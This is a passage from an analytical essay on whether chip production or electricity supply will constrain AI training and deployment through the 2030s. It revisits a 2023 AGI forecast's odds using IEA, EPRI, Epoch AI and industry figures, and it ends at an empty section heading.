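The fastest-growing alternative in the United States is burning gas on site. Kauf (2026) counted 47 GW of such projects in *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation from June. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber on the agency's November outlook, says that about 180 GW of gas plants linked to US data centres had been planned by August, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. The larger figure probably includes plants that would feed the grid.

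In its April report the IEA found from satellite images that about one-fifth of the on-site projects had started clearing land or building. It expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to be powering data centres by 2030. An isolated site needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and swings in demand, and the IEA estimates that its capacity must exceed its load by 30 to 70 percent. At that rate, the plants would support roughly 9 to 21 GW of data centres. On-site plants need the same scarce turbines as ordinary power stations, so the IEA doubts that they will be faster for large projects. Some companies have turned to adapted jet engines instead, but Tom's Hardware reports shortages of those too.

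Solar panels avoid the turbine shortage, but they need much more land and storage. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output over day and night, so a steady load of 1 GW would need about 4 GW of panels and enough batteries to last the night. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, though mainly to smooth the rapid swings in AI workloads. Technology companies have renewable power contracts that cover almost half of what data centres consume, but these contracts don't provide grid connections. Coal and gas plants generate close to 60 percent of the electricity data centres use.

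Small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build largely in factories, could add to supply in the 2030s. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, agreements between data-centre operators and the reactors' developers rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. These agreements are conditional, and the first reactors are not due until around 2030, so 45 GW is closer to an upper limit for the mid-2030s than a forecast.

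Agreeing to use less power when the grid is short may be the cheapest way for a data centre to connect sooner. A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so it has spare capacity most of the time. Some grid operators offer "non-firm" connections, which let data centres join earlier in exchange for this flexibility. A site that shut down for 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, would lose 1 percent of that year's computing. If the arrangement let it open a year earlier, it would gain a year of use from its chips, or a fifth of their working life if they last five years. Cutting power is easier for training runs, which can pause and resume, than for services with customers waiting.

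### Powering one very large site

Total capacity says little about whether one developer can gather enough power to train a single model. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025 and would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Their projection combines three trends:

power growth = growth in computing ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in length of run).

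The forecast of 4 to 16 GW assumes that computing grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 33 to 52 percent and the length of a run 10 to 20 percent. The middle of those ranges gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold growth in power each year. The low and high ends of the forecast correspond to yearly growth of 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold, the 10th and 90th percentiles of a simulation that drew all three rates at random. The lower rate also matches the trend since 2018.

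The projection assumes that developers will build larger clusters when they can't make runs longer, but they might train smaller models instead. Epoch AI also cautions that the projection leaves out limits on power supply and that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

Another projection, from Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, gives a similar answer. If past trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025). The projection essentially doubles power every year. Five doublings from the 300 megawatts that EPRI expected xAI's Colossus cluster to draw in late 2025 give 9.6 GW. The cost now looks too low, because the IEA puts a leading AI data centre at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, or $360 billion to $450 billion for a 9 GW site.

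Construction is currently ahead of this trend. Growing from New Carlisle's 1.1 GW to 9 GW by mid-2030 takes three doublings, or one about every 14 months, while the record has recently doubled every 10 months.

Even so, 9 GW in one place is much harder to supply than 9 GW spread over a continent. When Colossus drew about 150 MW, it accounted for 5 percent of peak demand on Memphis's utility, which implies a peak of about 3 GW. A 9 GW site would need three times that much, all delivered over lines to a single location. PYMNTS reports that Epoch AI's researchers equated 9 GW with nine nuclear reactors and noted that no existing industrial facility operates on that scale.

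Server load in AI data centres also repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. At a 9 GW site, demand could rise or fall by 4.5 GW almost at once unless batteries absorb the change. If the same load were spread among a hundred sites running different jobs, many of the swings would cancel out.

Operators also tend to build near each other and near cities, which adds to the strain. Nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, and Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

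Developers can get around the power limits of a single site by splitting a training run across several sites. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Google reportedly links sites 15 to 50 miles apart. The computers have to exchange updates constantly, so longer distances slow the work and require large amounts of new fibre-optic cable. Splitting a run between sites on the same local grid does not relieve a shortage across that grid.

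Running AI for customers is much easier to spread across sites than training, because each request can go to a different data centre. The limit on power at a single site is therefore less serious for the AGI workforce in the 2023 paper, which consists of many copies working separately, than for the training run that produces it. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI power.

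The amount of training a 9 GW site could do depends on its chips. At 1,700 watts each, 9 GW would run 5.3 million H100s. At the paper's assumed 1e15 useful operations a second per chip, they would do about 9e28 operations in a 200-day run. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips has recently improved by 40 percent a year. If that rate held from 2023 to 2030, the same power would give about 1e30 operations, which is the paper's brain-based estimate for training. The paper's highest figure for training, nearly 1e35, is about 100,000 times larger. No plausible network of sites could supply that much without a very large improvement in chips or algorithms.

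### The 2023 odds against current capacity

Few of these forecasts include probabilities. EPRI's range for the largest training runs is one exception. The IEA describes four cases for total demand, from strong growth to serious setbacks, but doesn't assign them probabilities, and BloombergNEF publishes single numbers. BloombergNEF's revisions still give a rough guide to the uncertainty. Its forecast for 2035 grew 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, in 15 months, so the standard deviation of 0.5 used for each supply in the continuous version of the 2023 forecast looks reasonable.

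Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave explicit odds for each level of power.

| Power needed (GW) | Odds in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | One site exceeds it |
| 10 | 95% | AI capacity passed it around 2025 |
| 100 | 67% | EPRI and the IEA's figures imply AI will pass it by about 2030 |
| 1,000 | 33% | Above all the projections for 2035 |
| 10,000 | 5% | Three times the world's current electricity use |

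As with wafers, reaching a level means that the industry can supply that much power, but AGI would still have to share it with other uses of AI. The probability of reaching 10 GW should now be 99 percent. Reaching 100 GW also looks close to certain, because mainstream projections get there about 13 years before the deadline. Those projections rely on continued investment, so 95 percent seems fair.

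The 1,000 GW level is harder to judge. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives IEA figures for world electricity consumption of 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030, an increase of about 1,100 TWh a year. Running 1,000 GW continuously for a year would use 8,760 TWh, equal to about eight years of that growth. At the half load typical of data centres, it would use about four years of growth.

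If AI used three-quarters of the 2,354 TWh that BloombergNEF forecasts for data centres in 2035, it would draw about 200 GW on average, which at half load means about 400 GW of capacity. AI capacity would then have to grow 12 percent a year to reach 1,000 GW by 2043. Data centres' electricity use has grown that fast since 2017, though from a much smaller base. Starting from EPRI's 120 GW in 2030, AI capacity would have to grow 18 percent a year to reach 1,000 GW by 2043.

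Cost is a reason for doubt, since 1,000 GW would cost $40 trillion to $50 trillion at the IEA's current cost per gigawatt. The agency expects total investment in AI data centres of $32 trillion by 2050, which at today's prices would buy 640 to 800 GW, including replacements for worn-out chips. But the paper assumes a world where AGI already works, which would give investors much more reason to pay, so the original 33 percent still seems defensible.

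Raising the odds for 10 and 100 GW to 99 and 95 percent lifts the paper's average chance of enough power from 57 to 61 percent. Also setting the odds for 1,000 GW at 20 or 50 percent would make the average 60 or 64 percent. The paper's own hardware sizing implies that AGI needs ten times as much power per wafer. If so, the same changes at 10 and 100 GW raise the average from 43 to 47 percent, and the odds for 1,000 GW apply to a need for only 10 million wafers.

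## Will chip output and power supply move together?

Chip output and power supply should move together to some extent, because the companies that buy AI chips also pay for much of the electricity supply behind them. A boom or slump in AI spending therefore pushes both in the same direction. But different firms make the chips and the power equipment, in different countries and at different speeds. A war over Taiwan, the most damaging single event for chip output, would also leave most power stations elsewhere running.

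The question is whether chip output and power supply would still be related if researchers knew exactly how much computing AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume they would not, treating the two as independent at each level of need.

### The same companies' money

Early in 2026, Patel's firm forecast that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would invest about $600 billion between them that year. That money pays for both chips and power, but the power equipment arrives later. Patel said large parts of the $180 billion Google planned to spend were going on data-centre construction for 2027 and on deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029. If Google halved its budget next year, its chip purchases would fall almost at once, but its turbine deliveries would fall only two or three years later. A forecast for the mid-2030s can ignore that lag unless spending slumps near the end of the forecast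 period.

AI revenue drives spending on both chips and power, and each extra dollar of revenue requires them in nearly fixed proportions. Patel assumed that Anthropic would keep adding $6 billion of revenue a month. Ten months of that growth would require about $40 billion of computing, or 4 GW at a rental cost of $10 billion a gigawatt. By his wafer figures, that 4 GW would need about 240,000 logic wafers. If customers stopped paying, demand for chips and power would disappear together.

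Investors can also cut off chips and power at the same time. For about four months in 2025, according to Patel, suppliers refused to sign computing deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two companies building data centres for it, fell sharply. The doubts faded after OpenAI raised $110 billion, but had returned for smaller firms by late 2026. CoreWeave's shares had lost a third of their value since January and its interest bill had reached $846 million a quarter, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, a Bulgarian news report. Shares in IREN, a similar company whose net debt had grown from $216 million to $4.43 billion, fell 42 percent in a month. Both firms borrow to buy chips and to house them, so a lender who loses confidence stops spending on both.

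A few buyers account for much of the total, which strengthens the link between chip output and power supply. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to building 12 GW by 2030, which would need about 730,000 logic wafers. If OpenAI ran out of money, chip makers and power suppliers would lose the same customer.

### Recession, legal limits and faster building

A recession would cut AI budgets, but it would also free some of both inputs. People would buy fewer phones and factories would use less electricity, leaving more wafers, memory and grid capacity for any AI company that still had cash. High prices are already freeing memory in a similar way. Kiến Thức's *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã*, a Vietnamese report from December 2026, cites an estimate that smartphone shipments fell about 20 percent in the third quarter as memory became more expensive. PC shipments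 fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million.

Chip supply would probably take longer than power supply to recover from a slump. Patel says chip suppliers are reluctant to expand because of past booms and busts, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that today's memory shortage could end in overcapacity. Another bust would make these firms more cautious for years. A utility takes less risk because it can sell a power station's output to homes and factories if data centres don't want it.

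Legal limits on AI, or an agreement among developers to pause, would also reduce demand for both chips and power. The size of the reduction would depend on what the limit covers and how long it lasts. If developers stopped training new models for a few months, they could keep using their chips to serve customers, and few orders would change. If investors expected a cap on model size to last ten years, they would cancel both fabs and power stations. A ban on new data centres would reduce chip orders because customers would have nowhere to install the chips.

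AI could also speed up construction. About 5,000 people worked at the peak on a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the US has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to get round it by having factories in Asia assemble whole blocks of a data centre, with some help from robots. Robots good enough to do much of the remaining work could also build fabs and power lines. That matters most at the top of the 2023 table, where supplying 100 million wafers and 1,000 GW would take exceptional growth in both. Faster construction would make both more likely, though it would do less to shorten the delays that permits and public hearings cause for power lines.

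### The electricity that chip factories use

Chip output also depends on power directly, because fabs run day and night and a brief interruption can ruin wafers. TSMC uses almost 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. A Russian report, *TSMC потребляет 9% электроэнергии Тайваня* (2026), puts the share at about 9 percent, based on 25.55 TWh a year. That figure was the company's worldwide use in 2024, according to 聯合新聞網, and use rose 12.6 percent to 28.77 TWh in 2025. The 2025 total is an average draw of 3.3 GW, which is small beside what the world's AI data centres use, but most of it comes from Taiwan's grid.

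Taipower, Taiwan's state utility, expects the chip industry's electricity consumption to rise from 52 TWh in 2026 to 80 TWh in 2030 and 110 TWh in 2035, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體快速擴張吃電！估2035年台灣每發三度電 1/3將貢獻給半導體*. The industry's share of national consumption would rise from 18 to 30 percent between 2026 and 2035. These estimates imply that chip makers will account for about 85 percent of the growth in Taiwan's electricity use. Taipower's chairman, Tseng Wen-sheng, said that companies now build fabs much faster than a utility can build power infrastructure, and that many check whether Taipower can supply them before deciding to invest. A draft law would require about 400 large users to build some of their own generation and storage.

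Taiwan imported 95 percent of its energy in 2025. Natural gas, which arrives by ship, produced nearly 48 percent of its electricity, up from 17 percent in 2006, and about a third of the gas came from Qatar. The island keeps only 11 days of gas in reserve, and demand for electricity in July can be 40 percent higher than in February.

In 2026, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran tested this arrangement by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for Qatari gas. In March, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* gave Taiwan's chip industry only days. The government bought replacement cargoes, and Miller's *Usines de puces électroniques* noted that Taiwan could also burn more coal. In June, the state company CPC expected Qatari shipments to resume in early September (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by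 September*). By late July the conflict had spread to the Red Sea, but Taiwan's domestic supply was still stable, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026).

Opinions still differ on how safe the fabs are. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that losing Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected this (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). Yu (2026), an industry analyst, concluded in *Taiwan can power its AI chip boom — but not with green energy* that there would be enough electricity for the expansion, though not from renewable sources. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support the ministry, because they showed that Taiwan can replace one supplier, but other sea routes stayed open at the time.

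Helium supply may be more vulnerable than natural gas supply. Chip makers use helium to cool wafers and machines, and changing supplier takes months of testing. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chip industry bought nearly 88 percent of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Even so, a mild shortage might have little effect on AI. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics suggested that chip makers would put profitable AI chips ahead of other products. Chip makers also have some protection against power failures. During Taiwan's 2021 blackouts, TSMC had voltage dips but used backup generators to keep production going.

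None of this links chip output closely to the power available for AI, because more than 70 percent of AI data centres are in the United States, by Patel's count. A gas shortage in Taiwan does not reduce the power supply to those data centres, and a transformer shortage in Virginia does not slow a fab in Tainan. The two are weakly connected through fuel, since Taiwan is replacing Qatari gas partly with American gas, which US data centre operators also want to burn.

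### A war over Taiwan

A war would cut chip output far more than a fuel shortage would. Patel expects the industry to be able to add hundreds of gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, but only 10 to 20 GW, all from Intel and Samsung, if Taiwan's fabs were lost. That is at least 90 percent below his ceiling of 200 GW. Flying TSMC's engineers out would not restore output quickly, because they would still need new fabs and tools. Some of those tools contain chips made in Taiwan, so losing the island would also slow the production of new tools.

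Power stations in Texas would keep running. Patel expects the world economy to shrink, which would reduce the money for new stations, but the immediate result would be buildings that have power but few new chips to put in them.

If a war cut wafer output tenfold for the rest of the forecast period but left power supply unchanged, the chance of meeting each wafer requirement would equal the chance the 2023 table gives for a requirement ten times larger. The average chance of enough wafers would fall from 51 to about 37 percent, and the chance of enough wafers and power from 46 to about 35 percent. Almost every future with enough chips would also have enough power, so the outcome would depend mainly on chip supply. These figures are too pessimistic for a war in the near future, since other countries would have until 2043 to rebuild chip production. The paper accounts for war in a separate step.

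### Different suppliers and different delays

Chip making depends on so few firms that an accident at ASML or its mirror supplier, Zeiss, could delay advanced chip production worldwide. Power equipment has many more makers, so the failure of any one would matter much less. Patel tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fuelled generators alone, including firms that adapt jet engines and ship engines, and he expects several types of generator to supply tens of gigawatts each by 2030.

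The two industries also respond to shocks at different speeds. Patel says that a fab takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one, and that Amazon has finished some in eight months. But data centres also need power, and grid connections usually take much longer. After a shock in 2033, there might be enough time to add gas engines by 2035 but not fabs. If the missing item were a power line, there might be time to add fabs but not the line.

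Export controls apply to chips and the machines that make them, while local councils and voters affect data centre sites, so local opposition slows the power side without reducing chip output. In a September 2026 survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 11 percent of people supported an AI data centre near their home and 65 percent opposed it. Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that stalled or slipped in the second quarter. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt with its chips at $50 billion, so these projects come to about 1.4 GW, or several times more if their stated values leave out the chips. He expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026.

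### Trading chips for power

An owner short of either chips or power can partly make up for it by using more of the other. AI chips run at roughly one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Patel says pushing this to two watts, with better cooling, might give about 20 percent more performance. The trade also works in the other direction, because chips run more efficiently at lower power. One gigawatt can run half a million chips at 2 kilowatts each. If the trade is symmetrical and applies to the whole server, those chips could be used as follows.

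| Chips | Power | Computing, in chips at normal power |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 GW | 500,000 |
| 500,000 | 2 GW | 600,000 |
| 1 million | 1 GW | 830,000 |
| 1 million | 2 GW | 1 million |

A surplus of chips or power still adds some computing capacity, so capacity is not simply the smaller of the two supplies. Doubling the chips on a fixed gigawatt increases computing by two-thirds, while doubling the power to a fixed number of chips increases it by a fifth. Both gains are small on the scale of the 2023 forecast, where each step is a factor of ten.

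Owners can also trade one input for the other by keeping old chips longer when new ones are scarce, or replacing them sooner when power is scarce. If chips' energy efficiency improves 40 percent a year, a chip three years older than the newest needs about 2.7 times as much electricity for the same work.

Owners have little reason to replace chips early to save on electricity. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50. Owners would replace working chips only if their power connection was full and they couldn't get a bigger one at a reasonable price.

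### How the shortage has moved

In 2023, a shortage of chip packaging limited the supply of AI chips. In March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that they expected this shortage to ease and data centres to become the limit. They estimated how much electricity forecast chip shipments would need and compared it with data from a survey of more than 3,500 North American data centres. They forecast that the computing equipment in the world's data centres would need 96 GW by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, and that AI would cause 90 percent of the increase.

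Many existing data centres were also unsuitable for AI. A typical rented one could supply about 12 kilowatts per rack, enough for only one eight-processor H100 server, which draws about 10. Meta stopped work on planned data centres to redesign them for AI.

By March 2026 Patel thought the limit was moving back to chips. AI companies could at first take wafers and memory from makers of phones and computers, while packaging and power had to expand from a small base. But packaging lines and data centres proved quicker to build than fabs. By then Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so little was left to take from other industries.

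Memory prices later in the year support his claim. Sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times the figure a year earlier, on only about 4 percent more chips. The contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 to $48 in eleven months. When buyers pay that much more for almost the same number of chips, producers are making nearly as many as they can.

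At the end of 2024, when data centres had supposedly taken over as the limit, the main AI chip designers were still using almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Different companies were short of different things at the same time.

Each shortage also attracted investment in the scarce input, as TSMC's packaging expansion shows. Such investment tends to keep the two supplies roughly matched over several years, even when unrelated events disturb them. A low forecast for one input can also hold back supply of the other, because a developer who expects chips to be scarce in 2030 has little reason to order a power station for that year.

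### The 2026 dispute

The disagreement in 2026 was about whether chips or power would limit AI for the rest of the decade. Patel argued that chips would, and that by 2028 or 2029 the limit would be ASML's output of EUV tools. He accepted that getting enough power would be hard, but he thought buyers could overcome a shortage by paying more. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 a kilowatt, and a less efficient one might cost $3,500. If a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion, using the less efficient plant raises the generator's share of the cost from 3 to 7 percent.

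He also pointed to the US grid's spare capacity outside peak hours. With enough batteries or standby generators to cover the peaks, about 20 percent of the grid's capacity, or 200 GW, could go to data centres. He conceded that the regulatory side would not be easy.

Memory makers also expected chips to stay scarce. Forss (2026) reported in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that SK Hynix had warned the shortage could last until 2030. Micron had sold more than 75 percent of its 2027 financial year output in advance, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that demand for its systems exceeded supply.

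Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2026 that several chip makers were planning around the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that there was a limit to how fast companies could build data centres. The chips waiting for electricity at Microsoft and Amazon support his point, as do the long waits for grid connections.

All of them have a financial stake in this. SK Hynix and Micron benefit from talk of a shortage when they negotiate long contracts, and Patel's firm sells chip industry data to investors. Altman buys chips and would normally gain from a glut, so his warning not to expect too many orders deserves some weight.

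The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Altman accepted that supply was still behind demand in the short term, and Patel thinks chip making may catch up around 2035, after which energy would matter more. For 2026 and 2027, the best evidence is the price of memory, which supports Patel's view. The evidence for 2030 is weaker, because his case depends on regulators allowing data centres to use spare grid capacity and on the delivery of hundreds of gigawatts of ordered generators. A forecaster looking at 2035 has no good reason to treat either chips or power as the input that won't run short.

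### Why purchases hide the limits

Comparing the number of AI chips installed each year with the power supplied to them would reveal very little about whether chip output and power supply move together. Companies buy chips and power to fit each other, so both figures follow whichever supply was smaller and would match almost perfectly even if the supplies themselves did not move together.

In an invented example, the limits on chips and power vary over four years, and the correlation between them is exactly zero.

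| Year | Chips available (GW) | Power available (GW) | Chips installed (GW) | Power used (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An analyst who saw only the last two columns would find a correlation of 1 and conclude that the two supplies always rise and fall together. Real records are misleading in the same way, because nobody publishes how many chips the world could have made in a year when power was the limit.

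Power figures based on chip or server numbers, such as the IEA's and EPRI's, make this worse. The 96 GW forecast from Patel and colleagues also uses these numbers, but they avoided the problem by counting buildings from separate records as well.

Announcements are weak evidence too. Requests for grid connections in the United Kingdom grew from 41 to 125 GW, but Forss stresses that reserving capacity is different from building it. If one AI company's plans lead both a memory maker and a utility to raise their forecasts, the two forecasts will agree but won't be independent evidence.

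Prices, delivery times and idle stock are more useful because they show which input was short. Memory sales in 2026 show a limit on chips, and racks in a warehouse without electricity show a limit on power. But a forecaster could still mistake the scarcity of both turbines and memory in 2026 for two supplies failing together, when the same boom had raised demand for both.

### Adding up the forces

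The table rates how far each force could move chip output and power supply by the mid-2030s. These ratings are judgments, because no reliable measurements of the forces exist.

| Force | Chips | Power for AI | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' budgets, investor confidence, AI revenue | Strong, either way | Strong, two or three years later | Together |
| Recession | Moderate fall, slow recovery | Smaller fall | Together |
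| Long-lasting legal limit or pause | Strong fall | Strong fall | Together |
| AI and robots speeding up construction | Possibly a strong rise | Rise, held back by permits | Together |
| Money moving to the scarcer input | Rises when scarce | Rises when scarce | Together, over several years |
| Fuel shortage in Taiwan | Small fall in 2026, larger if sea routes close | Almost none | Apart |
| War over Taiwan | Fall of 90 percent or more | Small fall | Apart |
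| Shortage of EUV tools or memory | Strong limit | None directly | Apart |
| Local opposition and grid queues | None directly | Moderate fall | Apart |

These ratings can give a rough correlation. Suppose the shared forces would typically move each supply up or down by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. If each supply has a total standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the correlation between them is 0.3² ÷ 0.5², or 0.36. If the need were known exactly and each supply had an even chance of meeting it, the chance that both would meet it would be 31 percent, compared with 25 percent if they were independent.

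Factors that affect only chips or only power lower the correlation between them. If the risk of war over Taiwan raised the standard deviation for chips from 0.5 to 0.6, the correlation would drop to 0.30 and the chance of having enough of both would drop to just under 30 percent. The war would lower that chance much more by making it less likely that there are enough chips.

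## How do other forecasts combine the two limits?

Most other forecasts that cover both chips and power estimate an amount, such as the size of the largest training run or the number of AI chips in the world, rather than a probability. Comparing them with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 46 percent probability requires knowing what each one measures and how it connects chips and power.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

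In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run one US developer could carry out by 2030. It considered four limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and latency, which is the time chips need to calculate and exchange results at each step of training. It expressed all four in the same unit, the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The power estimate starts from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity, which would grow to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15 percent a year. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI power and put 80 percent of its share into one training run. That run would get 26 percent of the AI power, or 8 GW.

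The chip estimate assumes that production of AI processors, limited by packaging and memory, grows 30 to 100 percent a year, and that new chips get 44 percent faster each year. The central estimate is that one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates an 80 percent chance that each range below contains the true value.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
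|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several regions | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 operations would likely be feasible, and that power would limit scaling first, followed by chips.

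### Where the 2e29 comes from

Epoch AI gives explicit rules for the power limit. Its simulation takes the smaller of the training compute allowed by electricity and by the data links between sites. It then takes the larger of that and what a single campus could do. Epoch AI gives no rule for combining all four limits into its estimate of 2e29 FLOP.

The figure matches two simpler estimates. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5e25 operations, and six more years of fourfold annual growth gives 5e25 × 4⁶, or 2e29. The middle of the power range for several regions, on a logarithmic scale, is also 2e29. The study is therefore best read as testing whether the existing trend would hit a limit before 2030, and by its estimates the trend stays just within the limits.

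We can also combine Epoch AI's published ranges by simulating many futures and taking the smallest limit in each. The results below are our calculations and do not appear in the study. They treat each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Power and chips allow a median run of 1.5e29 to 1.8e29, depending on how closely the two are correlated. Adding data lowers the median to between 1.1e29 and 1.3e29. A run of 2e29 has a 44 to 48 percent chance of being feasible with power and chips alone, and a 36 to 39 percent chance with data included.

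The word "likely" is therefore stronger than the ranges alone support. Epoch AI could defend it by saying that it chose conservative estimates. It assumed no power beyond what utilities and analysts already forecast, and it left out training data generated by AI models.

### Shared assumptions

The power and chip limits are linked because they use some of the same quantities:

power limit = AI power × developer's share × operations per unit of energy × run length

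chip limit = AI chips × developer's share × operations per chip per second × fraction of peak speed achieved × run length.

Epoch AI assumed that a training run lasts two to nine months and that the leading developer has 16 to 40 percent of both chips and power. It estimated the power share from data on who owned chips, because it had more information about chips and expected the two shares to be similar. Both limits double if a run lasts six months instead of three, and both fall if the leading developer has a smaller share.

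These shared assumptions create only a weak correlation between the two limits. On a logarithmic scale, the ranges imply standard deviations of 0.78 for the power limit, 0.66 for the chip limit, 0.25 for run length and 0.16 for the developer's share. If each simulated future uses the same run length and share for both limits, these assumptions produce a correlation of (0.25² + 0.16²) ÷ (0.78 × 0.66), or about 0.17.

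Epoch AI also directly linked growth in US data-centre power to growth in chip production, using a normal copula with a rank correlation of 0.5. It reasoned that large investments in chips would bring large investments in power. If everything the two limits don't share were correlated at 0.5, the overall correlation between them would be about 0.6.

Two of the study's other correlations seem to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI lists run length as correlated at +0.5 with growth in power and with growth in chip production. Its reasoning is that developers will train for longer if either is scarce, which implies a negative correlation. If the simulation uses the signs as listed, scenarios with more power and chips also tend to have longer runs, which widens the ranges for both limits and makes the limits more strongly correlated. With negative signs, longer runs would make up for part of a shortage.

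### What has happened since 2024

The trend behind the 2e29 FLOP forecast has held so far. Fourfold growth from 5e25 FLOP would give about 2e26 by mid-2025, and training xAI's Grok 4 used 5e26.

Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer output to rise 5 to 20 percent a year, but it rose about 50 percent in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate, it would reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029. A training run using 26 percent of that total would have about 200 million, twice the 2024 study's central estimate.

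The 2024 study's power estimate also looks low. Current projections put AI capacity above 100 GW worldwide by 2030. If the United States keeps half of that, as Epoch AI assumed in its projection with EPRI, it will have more than 50 GW, compared with 30 GW in the study. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. The study's assumptions gave the largest company about 10 GW in 2030. But OpenAI's figure is an internal forecast, and much of that capacity still has to be built.

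A training run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 therefore looks more likely now than the 2024 ranges implied. The claim that power will limit training before chips do has held up less well, since memory was very scarce in 2026, although some buyers did have chips waiting for electricity.

### Extending every trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, takes a simpler approach. For each input, Epoch AI measured recent growth, looked for an obvious reason it would stop, and extended the trend if it found none. On that basis, the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 1e29 operations, a thousand times more than in 2025. They would need around 10 GW of power and hardware costing about $200 billion.

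This method works out how much of each input the same growth in computing would require. It therefore assumes that chips, power and money rise together, and it never compares a chip limit with a power limit. Epoch AI did consider what could break the trends, including a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy, but it gave no probabilities for these events. It called investment a key uncertainty because investment interacts with every other bottleneck.

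The largest training runs can also outgrow the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. If the largest run grew a thousandfold over the same period without lasting longer, it would occupy about 39 percent of the capacity, near the top of the range assumed for one developer in the 2024 study. If capacity instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as it has more recently, the share would be about 26 percent.

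The report's electricity projection is hard to score because the report contains two. One is that AI will use 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, or about 320 TWh based on the report's figure for total world use. The other, in a worked example, is 640 TWh. The IEA's current forecast for AI-focused data centres, 465 TWh, falls between them. Revenue has grown faster than the threefold annual growth the report projected, at least at Anthropic, where annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

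### Working out power from chips

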